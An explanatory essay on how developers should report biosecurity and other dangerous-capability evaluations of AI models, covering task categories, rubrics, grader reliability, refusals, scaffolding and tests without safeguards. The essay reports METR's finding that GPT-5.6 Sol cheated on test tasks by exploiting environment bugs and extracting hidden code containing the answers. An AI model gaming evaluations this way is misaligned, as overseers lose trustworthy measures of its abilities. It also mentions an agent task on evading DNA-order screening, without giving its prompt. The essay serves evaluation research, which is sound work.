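The Claude Opus 4 report's description of a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions" is also fairly informative but leaves out the most useful fact. Anthropic used 33 questions written by biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte. It set its level of concern at 27 questions on which the model matched or beat the experts. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, and two earlier Claude models had managed 18.

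The model beat the experts on 52% of the questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 69%. The threshold for concern was 82%, so sampling error probably does not explain why the model scored below it. The threshold counted ties with the experts, but the published description of the score mentions only questions on which the model did better. If the score excluded ties, the model was closer to the threshold than it seemed. Anthropic also warned that the human grading was unreliable.

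The larger problem is that readers cannot tell what the 33 questions required the model to do. Anthropic said they covered specific steps in making a weapon, and elsewhere in the report listed open-ended questions about such steps among its methods. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required the model to retrieve facts or to reason and plan. They also could not tell whether a good answer was a high-level summary or a detailed technical one.

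A breakdown by task category would have answered the first of these questions. The table below shows two imaginary ways in which a model could have reached the same total:

| Task category | Questions | Model A beats experts | Model B beats experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Troubleshooting | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Planning | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 17 |

Model A mostly knows facts, many of which a determined person might find without it. Model B is better than experts at working out why something has failed and planning what to do next, which could matter far more to an amateur. Both models' total of 17 is "well below" the level of concern, but most readers would be much more worried about Model B. The table does not mention an organism, a technique or a step in making a weapon.

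Such small categories would give only rough estimates. Five out of eight is 63%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 96%. Readers could still notice a pattern as strong as the one in the table, and the developer could warn them not to read much into small differences.

Anthropic gave breakdowns for other tests in the same report. On four parts of the public benchmark LAB-Bench, Claude Opus 4 matched or exceeded the human score on three but fell well below it on interpreting figures. For a private virology test, Anthropic attributed the improvement over earlier models mainly to one of the test's two components. If it was safe to publish that much about a dangerous multi-step task, it was probably also safe to publish how 33 questions were divided among recall, troubleshooting and planning.

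### ABC-Bench

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, published much more about their biosecurity test for AI agents. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic had already used the test on their models. The paper sets out seven design principles. A good set of tests should:

- measure skills that could help someone cause serious biological harm, while limiting information hazards
- let the model use tools, as people's AI agents now do
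- sample a variety of skills
- follow the steps of a path to harm, so that testers can estimate success along the whole path
- use objective scoring that others can reproduce
- run quickly enough to keep up with new models
- include a precisely described human baseline

The benchmark has three tasks, each with up to ten variants. The model has to design DNA fragments, get fragments past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, or write code for a laboratory robot. All three give it programming tools, and two also allow web searches. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task and compared them with expert biologists who could program. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

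| Task | Experts' average | Models with a usable score | Range of their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 8 of 8 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Screening evasion | 0.22 | 4 of 8 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Laboratory robot | 0.20 | 8 of 8 | 0.51–1.00 |

Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that every tested agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. But on screening evasion, three models refused every time and a fourth refused about 90% of the time, so only half of the models had a usable score. Readers can correct the claim because the paper reports scores and refusals for each task.

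The breakdown also shows that models did best on fragment design and the robot task, where they could draw on published methods, and worst on screening evasion, which required more original reasoning. There is some evidence that the robot task score reflects real conditions. In three laboratory experiments, a real robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by OpenAI's older o4-mini-high model, after a human assistant had passed error messages back to the model. No such evidence exists for the other two tasks.

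Liu and colleagues also state that the benchmark's tasks do not cover every step on the path to harm, and that a model can largely complete them by writing code. The reliance on code may have put the experts at a disadvantage, since they would normally use specialised design tools. A high score is therefore strong evidence of skill at programming for biology but much weaker evidence of skill at the rest of the work.

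Liu and colleagues print the prompts for the fragment design and robot tasks but withhold the one for screening evasion to limit the hazard. They acknowledge the risk of an attention hazard and argue that their tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature. This argument is weak for screening evasion, because they attribute the low scores on that task partly to the lack of a published protocol. Withholding that prompt therefore seems right, although it means outsiders cannot check whether its wording affected the scores or refusals.

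The paper's detail also makes shorter reports more useful. Developers' model reports refer to the three tasks by name, and readers can look up the tools and success criteria in the paper. There is no comparable public description of "Bioweapons knowledge questions".

### When category labels are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it would still be accurate after a major change to the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its biological tests covered five stages of creating a threat, from ideation to release. The statement shows that OpenAI left no stage out entirely, but it would also be true if 90% of the questions were about ideation. Adding the number of questions for each stage would show how thorough the coverage was.

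Meta made its coverage easier to judge by sorting its chemical and biological tests into a grid. One axis separates knowledge from experimental design, and the other separates public tests, private tests of skills with both good and harmful uses, and private tests closely tied to harmful agents. Without knowing any of the questions, a reader can see that the only empty cell is private testing of experimental design skills with both good and harmful uses. The two skill labels are still broad, and Meta accepts that they do not cover every ability that could help an attacker.

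More specific labels show more clearly what a test covers, but they can begin to identify a threat. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) proposed a structure for biological tests called a Task-Query Architecture. According to *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), the framework arranges threats into categories, tasks and queries, and takes account of the attacker's abilities. A developer could usually publish the broad categories but would usually have to withhold the queries. It would have to consider the tasks one at a time, since some name an ordinary laboratory skill and others reveal a problem an attacker would need to solve.

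Labels can also be too narrow when combined. Suppose the spinach test has four skills and five stages of the experiment. A table of skills by stages has 20 cells, averaging only five tasks each. In a dangerous field, an attacker could learn from a high score in one cell which problem the model solves well and at which stage. Separate tables for skills and stages would still let readers judge the coverage of each without revealing how well the model performs on a particular skill at a particular stage.

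Exact percentages can reveal how many tasks a category contains, even when a report leaves the number out. Meta broke down its Cybench results by difficulty, giving the success rate for each group but not the number of challenges. The rates fit groups of 14, 18 and 8, which add up to the known total of 40. This does no harm because Cybench is public, but a developer that wanted to hide the size of a category in a private biological test would have to round the scores or merge small categories.

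## Describing the grading

To interpret a score, readers need to know not only what the tasks were like but also what counted as a right answer and who decided. Testers mark answers in four main ways. They can compare each answer with a key, ask people to mark it against a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must contain), have an autograder apply the rubric, or check an end state, such as whether the model's program produces the right output.

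| Marking method | Safe to publish for almost any test | Often has to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Who wrote and checked the key; how closely an answer must match it | The key |
| Human graders | Structure of the rubric; unit of credit; graders per answer; blinding; treatment of disputes; level of agreement | Marking criteria that describe hazardous steps |
| Autograder | Model and version; redacted instructions; number of marks per answer; comparison with experts | The same criteria, and any model answers in the instructions |
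| End-state check | What counts as finished; partial credit; rules on cheating | Checking code that reveals the solution |

The unit of credit is the smallest thing that earns a mark, and it can affect scores even when the answer key is simple. The spinach question about the almost blank paper asked for both the cause and the remedy. If a model wrote only "use less solvent", a marker who required both parts would fail the answer, while one who marked each part separately would give it half credit. Stating this rule in one sentence would help readers judge how demanding the test was.

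### Why a rubric can be more dangerous than its question

In a dangerous field, the rubric contains the solution to a problem, while the question may reveal only that the testers are worried about it. The rubric lists the steps, separates the essential from the optional, and often gives more points to the parts that experts find hardest. Someone with only the rubric would have instructions that specialists had already checked.

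In December 2024, *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute, described a harmless test that asked models for step-by-step instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. The first criteria were to identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and to put the resistance gene in the chloroplasts, whose DNA does not spread through pollen. Those two criteria reveal the basic plan, yet meeting them was worth as little as 1 point out of 10. The higher levels of the rubric covered the laboratory work and what to do when it failed.

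Pencharz and colleagues also described how the rubric worked, and a developer could publish such a description for any subject. The autograder gave each answer two scores. The main score ran from 0 to 10, and to reach a level, an answer had to meet every requirement of that level and of all the levels below it. Answers scoring below 5 lacked an essential component, and those scoring 5 or more counted as "feasible". For the partial-credit score, each requirement was worth 1 to 4 points depending on its importance and difficulty.

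Without this explanation, readers could easily misread the main score. Two answers that lack the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The second answer is one correction away from being useful, and an attacker might find that correction elsewhere. Publishing scores with and without the missing component helps readers spot such cases.

For a dangerous task, the developer can describe the criteria by kind and give the total weight of each kind. If the spinach test had one long planning task, the description might read:

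> The rubric has 20 criteria worth 40 points in total. Five are about choosing materials (8 points), eight about carrying out the steps in order (14 points), five about recognising and fixing faults (15 points) and two about safety (3 points). An answer needs 24 points to pass.

A reader can work out from this that a model could earn 25 points and pass without fixing a single fault. That is a serious weakness if the threat model concerns amateurs who get stuck, and the reader can find it without seeing any of the criteria. But the developer should not attach a weight to a named step, since this could show an attacker which step the experts consider most important. The developer can use an invented criterion to show how much detail the graders expected.

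### Human graders

Besides the graders' qualifications, readers need to know how many people marked each answer, whether they knew who had written it, and what happened when they disagreed. Graders may mark an answer more harshly or more generously if they know a model wrote it. Hiding the source of each answer from graders, called blinding, is especially important when they also mark the human baseline.

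A sample text by McCaslin and colleagues shows how briefly a developer can cover all this. In it, three graders marked each answer independently, in random order and without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Their scores differed on 23% of the questions. They discussed each of these for 15 minutes and dropped the answer if they could not agree, as happened with 7% of the answers.

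Readers can use the last figure, the number of excluded answers, to check how much the exclusions could have changed the result. Suppose the graders of the spinach test had dropped seven of the 100 answers and passed 28 of the other 93, for a score of 30%. Counting all seven as right would raise the score to 35%, and counting them all as wrong would lower it to 28%, so the score would be well below the 50% level of concern either way. If the graders had dropped 30 answers, readers could not be so confident.

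The rule for settling disagreements between graders can change the score. If two graders pass an answer and a third fails it, the answer passes under majority vote, fails if the rule requires unanimity, and earns two-thirds of a mark if the testers average the grades. A strict rule keeps the score low, which helps a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a capability. Publishing the rule does not reveal what the graders disagreed about.

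### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A developer may report that two graders agreed on 90% of the answers. That can sound better than it is, because graders who fail almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

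If each grader passes 10% of the answers and they mark independently, they will both pass an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both fail it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. If the observed agreement is 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers. Both pass 5, both fail 85, and each passes another 5 that the other fails. They agree on 90 answers overall, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them passed. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, readers most need the graders to get those 15 right.

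An autograder can also be judged against how well people agree with each other. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and AI reasoning, human markers scored 88.6 for agreement with each other, and the autograder scored 87.4 for agreement with them. The benchmark's developers considered this close enough to use the autograder, which is reasonable if the aim is to replace a typical human marker. However, the similar scores do not show that the human markers or the autograder were reliable.

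A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when nearly all the answers fall into one category, so a low kappa does not always mean bad grading. The choice of statistic also matters, and a developer could pick the one that makes agreement look better. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a study of AI-written templates for medical consultations, human reviewers were in exact agreement 86.9% of the time. Their agreement was 0.612 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.904 by Gwet's AC1.

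For answers marked right or wrong, the simplest solution is to publish the four counts behind the statistic (5, 85, 5 and 5 in the example above). Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, and the counts would not help an attacker. Such counts would have shown how unreliable the human grading of Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions was.

Even perfect agreement between graders does not show that the marks are right, because if they follow the same faulty rubric, they will make the same mistakes. Pencharz and colleagues point out that an answer will score too low if it uses a valid approach that the rubric's writers did not think of.

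### Checking an autograder

An autograder can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes may all go in the same direction. In the petunia test, the autograder marked each answer ten times, and Pencharz and colleagues reported the median. Repetition reduces random variation but does not correct for an autograder that is consistently too lenient. Human experts re-marked a small sample of the answers the autograder had called feasible and downgraded more than 70% of the sample.

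The rubric required each answer to name the exact vector, the piece of DNA used to carry the new gene, but these answers often left it out. The autograder often accepted a generic vector, while the experts followed the rubric strictly. The autograder's figure of 86% feasible answers for OpenAI's o1-preview may therefore have been much too high. But the sample was small, and an answer could lose marks without falling below the feasibility threshold. The rubric may also have been too strict, and Pencharz and colleagues considered dropping the requirement. In a dangerous field, a developer could report the same problem by stating that the autograder accepted a general type of material where the rubric required a specific one.

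How testers set up the autograder also affects its accuracy. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared marks from five autograder designs with experts' marks on four tests, two of them in biology. The best design gave the model one complete rubric. Compared with basic autograders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points of the marking scale. More elaborate designs, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria or having software optimise the instructions, generally did worse. So a reader told only that "an AI model marked the answers" knows very little about how accurate the marks are.

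Naming the grading model also matters because McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that autograders recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. A developer that uses one of its older models to grade its new one should disclose this. The bias would tend to raise the score, so it is less of a problem for a claim that the model lacks a capability than for a comparison with competitors.

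Even with all these details, the marks need to be checked against human judgment. Dev and colleagues advise testers to validate an autograder against experts in the field before using it. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that the accuracy of their autograder for laboratory instructions needed more rigorous study.

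The type of check determines how readers can use it. In another sample text from STREAM, three experts re-marked a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. The autograder and the experts therefore put the answers in roughly the same order, but readers could not use this result to correct the score. An autograder that gave every answer half the experts' mark would have a perfect rank correlation, yet the average score would be half what it should be. The sample text would nevertheless earn full credit under STREAM.

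To do that, they need to know how often the autograder fails answers that experts consider right and how often it passes answers that experts consider wrong. The sample must therefore include answers that the autograder failed. The petunia check covered only answers that the autograder had called feasible, which was a sensible way to catch false alarms, but an inability claim depends more on how often the autograder fails answers that would have worked.

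### How grading errors shift a score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting scores for these two errors with a formula that dates from 1978. A model's observed score is made up of right answers that the grader passed and wrong answers that it passed by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × correct-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

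The correct-pass rate is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The spinach test's observed score of 30% could reflect very different true rates, depending on how good the grader was:

| Right answers the grader passes | Wrong answers the grader passes | Observed rate | True rate |
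|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 56% |
| 95% | 20% | 30% | 13% |

In the second row, the correction hardly matters. In the third, the published score is the same, but the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 0.56, which is above the level of concern. The last row shows a lenient grader, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

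A grader as inaccurate as the one in the third row can still agree with experts on most answers. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two graders who agreed on 90 of 100 answers, one is an expert whose marks are correct and the other is an autograder. The autograder passed 5 of the 10 answers the expert passed (50%) and 5 of the 90 the expert failed (about 6%). With those error rates, an observed score of 30% implies a true rate of about 55%. A developer could truthfully write that its autograder "agreed with experts on 90% of answers" and still be wrong about whether its model was above the threshold.

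The comparison with the threshold also depends on who marked the experts' answers. The model's 56% is above the threshold only if the experts' 50% is accurate, for example because people carefully marked their answers by hand. If the same poor grader marked the experts' answers, the formula gives them a true rate of (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 100%, which is far above the model's 56%. A report should state whether the same grader marked both groups. If it did, the comparison is fair only if the grader makes the same mistakes on people's answers as on the model's.

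Error rates are estimates, and basing them on a small sample makes the corrected score very uncertain. Suppose experts had re-marked 80 answers, 40 right and 40 wrong, to estimate the rates in the table. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would then run from about 18% to 49% for the true rate in the second row, with the upper end just below the level of concern. For the third row, it would run from about 27% to 87%, which is almost useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In that case, the developer should improve the grader rather than rely on the formula.

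A precise correction requires a substantial but manageable amount of hand-marking. In one example by Lee and colleagues, the grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the observed score is 30%. Even with unlimited test answers, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points would take about 200 hand-marked answers.

A score of zero does not show that a model solved nothing, because the grader may have missed correct answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that looked for faults in customer-transaction agents and found only about a fifth of the known types. It concludes that when such a judge reports no faults, readers cannot put any limit on the true rate without separate human checks. That is right when readers don't know how much the judge misses, but if they do know, they can set a rough limit. For example, if a grader passes one right answer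 in five and no wrong ones, a model with a true success rate of 15% would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks. A zero would therefore make true rates above 15% unlikely.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that the necessary information takes little space. In the study, an AI judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The paper also discloses that the judge was not tested on pairs in which humans wrote both comments, so the correction had to rely on the assumption that the same error rates applied to them.

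Dangerous-capability evaluations often need a similar assumption, because testers may check an autograder on one model's answers and then use it on the next model's. Newer models may give more detailed answers, and Pencharz and colleagues found that such answers exposed unanticipated gaps in the rubric. If testers then change the rubric, they should mark the older models' answers again, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should use the same criteria and graders for every model they compare. A report can safely state which models' answers the testers used to check the autograder and whether the rubric has changed since.

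### Cheating, refusals and broken runs

Checking an end state avoids many of these problems, since it takes little judgement to tell whether a file contains the right numbers. In an agent version of the spinach test, the model might have to measure the coloured bands in a photograph, and a program could accept any measurement within a millimetre of the true one. The developer can publish that tolerance. But the program checks only the result, so it would also pass a model that found the file with the correct measurements and copied them.

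This kind of cheating made a widely used measure, the time horizon, almost impossible to interpret for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the autonomous abilities of AI models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

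The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model for a skill the task was not meant to test. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

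The best rule depends on the purpose of the test. In an evaluation of hacking skills, breaking into the test's own files may be direct evidence of the dangerous capability, so recording it only as a failure would be misleading. Finding the answer key to a biology test shows little about skill in biology. Either way, if METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would not have known that another defensible rule gave one six times as high.

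Refusals can have a similar effect. In the spinach test, the model solved 30 of the 100 tasks. If it refused 40 of the others and got the remaining 30 wrong, it solved 50% of the 60 tasks it attempted, which is exactly the level of concern. The 30% is the better estimate of what a user would get from the model with its safeguards on, while the 50% may be closer to what the model can do without them, though the refused tasks could have been harder or easier than the rest.

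*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example of a published grading rule. The benchmark tests whether AI agents recognise hidden biological hazards and whether they refuse legitimate research. Its grading distinguishes between blocks by the provider's filter, refusals by the model and technical errors. When agents are asked to judge whether a request is safe, the pass rate includes only runs that return a valid decision. The paper also reports that 4,627 of 5,136 runs produced a scored verdict, so about 10% did not. It discloses these details while keeping the full set of tasks under restricted access.

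Runs can end up in the wrong group. ISED warns that an AI judge used to count refusals may make systematic mistakes, and recommends that people check a sample. An agent that gives a vague, useless answer may be refusing politely or may not know the answer, and the two cases have opposite implications for its capabilities.

Broken runs need a rule because testers can treat them inconsistently. If a tool crashes, they might rerun the task, count it as a failure or leave it out. Testers who investigate crashes only when a score looks surprisingly low will tend to push scores up, and investigating only surprisingly high scores tends to do the opposite. Testers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

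A developer can publish how it scores runs that the model solved, failed, refused, cheated on or could not finish for technical reasons, along with the number of each. Readers who prefer different rules can then recalculate the score. If a way of cheating would also work on other tests, the developer can keep it private until the testers have fixed the weakness, but can safely publish right away how many times the model used it.

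## Describing scaffolding, tools and other elicitation

Two developers can give the same model the same tasks, mark the answers the same way and still report very different scores, because one set the model up better. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

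Elicitation is harder to describe safely than grading. A set-up that makes a model better at a dangerous task in a test could also make it better at that task for an attacker, whereas knowing how many people marked each answer doesn't help an attacker.

### One model with two scores

A harmless benchmark shows how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple, unfamiliar video games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark published, on the same day, results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden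 reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

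The model's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, it scored about 36 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning, it did better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The maximum-effort runs cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

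ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness lets it compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result is closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation needs, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker set-up.

Reporting a score without naming the harness can mislead even people who follow the field closely. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a huge improvement.

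GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company examined the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that keep the reasoning and summarise old material, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score and used the article to recommend its own software interface, but the foundation's later tests of Astra support its finding.

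METR (2024) advises testers to distinguish "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on the model, from real ones. The model forgetting its own reasoning was a spurious failure, and OpenAI could trace it partly because the foundation publishes its testing code and game records. If the foundation had published only the score and the words "simple agent harness", outsiders would probably have concluded that the model was bad at games. A report on a biology test could describe the same two settings just as safely, since the description takes one sentence and OpenAI already uses both settings in its ordinary products.

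### Safe wording for each part of the set-up

Readers need seven details about the set-up besides the number of attempts and the computing budget. The table shows how a developer could word these for the spinach test. The figures are invented.

| Detail | Safe wording | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "We tested a version from two weeks before release. It scored 2 points below the released model on a public science test." | Whether the result applies to the released model |
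| Safeguards | "All safeguards were off. The model refused none of the 100 tasks." | Whether refusals could explain a low score |
| Prompting | "We explained how we would mark the answers and asked the model to reason before answering." | Whether the model knew what a good answer required |
| Tools | "The model could search the web and run Python code." | Whether it had the help that a real user would have |
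| Scaffolding | "The model wrote a plan, carried it out and then checked its answer." | Whether it had a chance to correct its mistakes |
| Fine-tuning | "We trained the model further on 2,000 school chemistry questions, none of them from the test." | Whether the result covers a user who can retrain the model |
| Time spent | "Three people spent 300 hours in total improving the set-up." | How the effort compares with what an attacker could manage |

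**Model version.** Developers often test a model before they finish training it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that these early versions are often less capable than the released one, so they ask developers that tested only an early version to estimate the difference. They accept a rough estimate because no established method exists. If a developer has several versions of a model or its scaffolding, METR recommends using the one that performs best, or explaining why the versions chosen were likely to do best.

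An outside evaluator should also name the company whose computers ran the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that providers may compress the same model or limit how much text it can take in at once, which can materially change what it can do.

**Prompting.** A prompt that suited an older model may suit a new one badly. If testers want to know what a model is capable of, the Network advises against requiring identical prompts for every model, because testers learn little from a poorly suited prompt. McCaslin and colleagues ask for example prompts where possible. In a dangerous field, the developer can publish the general instructions and leave out the test question.

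**Tools.** Web search and a programming environment come with many AI products, so naming them is harmless. But if a specialist program made the model much better at a hazardous design task, an attacker who learned its name would know what to install. The developer could write "a biological design program" publicly and give the program's name to an independent body.

**Fine-tuning** is further training on a narrower set of examples. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers learn much less from the words "custom fine-tuning" than from the type of data and the method. They require a description of the dataset for full credit. The Frontier Model Forum would keep specifics of the training data private, because someone could use such data to make another model more dangerous. A developer can largely satisfy both by publishing the number of examples and their general level and subject, such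 as "2,000 questions from university biology courses". It can also state how much the training raised the score.

The number of hours spent on elicitation is most informative when readers can compare it with the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it is concerned about, using fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups, better prompts and tools. The review rated this fairly highly but called for details on the resources the developer assumed attackers would have and the computing power used for fine-tuning. For example, three hundred hours of specialists' work is probably more than a few amateurs could match and far less than a state programme could devote.

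### Types of scaffolding

The simplest common scaffold, which testers call a ReAct agent, is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and reasons again. A planner-then-executor scaffold makes the model write a full plan before it has any tools, then passes the plan to a fresh session that carries it out. In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model divides the task into parts, carries them out, and reviews the work to decide whether it needs revision. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) adds set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another or debate the answer.

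These descriptions are safe to publish because they apply to any subject and have long been public. McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of an open-source scaffold as a sufficient description, since readers can look up the code.

Readers need to know the scaffold type because its effect on scores is hard to guess. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran the first three of these scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a public benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. At the harder of the two levels tested, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at that level, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their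 scaffolding. So readers can't correct a score for weak scaffolding by adding a standard number of points, or assume that scaffolding will matter less as models improve.

The 28-point gap may be an overestimate. It excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so scaffolding may not account for the whole gap. But even a 14-point gap could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Starace also cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-repair benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough elicitation.

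### Why an inability claim needs a test without safeguards

An inability claim means that a model could not give dangerous help even if its safeguards failed. A test with the safeguards on measures a mixture of skill and refusal. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 9% right, while another answers only one question in ten but gets 90% of those right. Both score 9%, but only the first model's score shows that it lacks the skill.

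Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found a similar difference in real models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what the models knew with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models answered nearly all of them. They then had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what a malicious user might ask, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

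On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe open-ended requests, and o1 with 10% to 15%. If testers had used only those requests and counted refusals as failures, o1 would have looked much less capable than GPT-4o, although the two had similar scores when they answered.

Bowen and colleagues therefore treat a result with safeguards on as only a lower bound on the harm that someone could do with the model. A high score still shows that the capability is present. A low score may support the separate claim that the released product refuses dangerous requests reliably enough to be safe, but readers then need to know how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results both with and without safeguards.

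When safeguards are on, a low score is better evidence of low capability if the model refused nothing than if it refused often. But it still isn't enough, because some safeguards don't work by refusing. Some developers use "unlearning", which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover that knowledge. A developer should therefore report both the kinds of safeguard that were active and the number of refusals.

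Vague descriptions of tests run without safeguards cause similar problems. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had described some of its test models as "low-refusal" without giving the refusal rate, and that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. A statement such as "The model refused 2 of 100 tasks" is much more informative and just as safe to publish.

Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at answering. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version of o1 with safeguards outscored the one without them on two chemical and biological tests. But Bowen and colleagues found that versions of Meta's Llama 3 that had been trained to refuse far fewer requests still answered multiple-choice chemistry questions as accurately. If a developer publishes both scores, readers can see whether the version without safeguards fairly represents the model's abilities.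 The developer doesn't need to explain how it removed the safeguards.

### The dispute over publishing enhancements

The Forum argues for keeping details of model enhancements within trusted networks because publishing them could draw attackers' attention to dangerous capabilities and help them misuse models. It accepts that these details help readers interpret a score and let other testers reproduce it, but its experts did not agree widely enough on making them public. STREAM, by contrast, requires the public report to list the elicitation methods, and to describe them in detail for full credit.

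The argument that a description draws attention to a capability is weak on its own. A report that gives a model's score on a biology test has already drawn that attention, and adding that the model could search the web hardly draws more. The argument that a description could work as instructions is much stronger. If testers spend months building a scaffold that takes a model from failure to success on a hazardous task, they have made something an attacker would want. Shevlane and colleagues urged caution about techniques like this, which took creativity or long experimentation to find.

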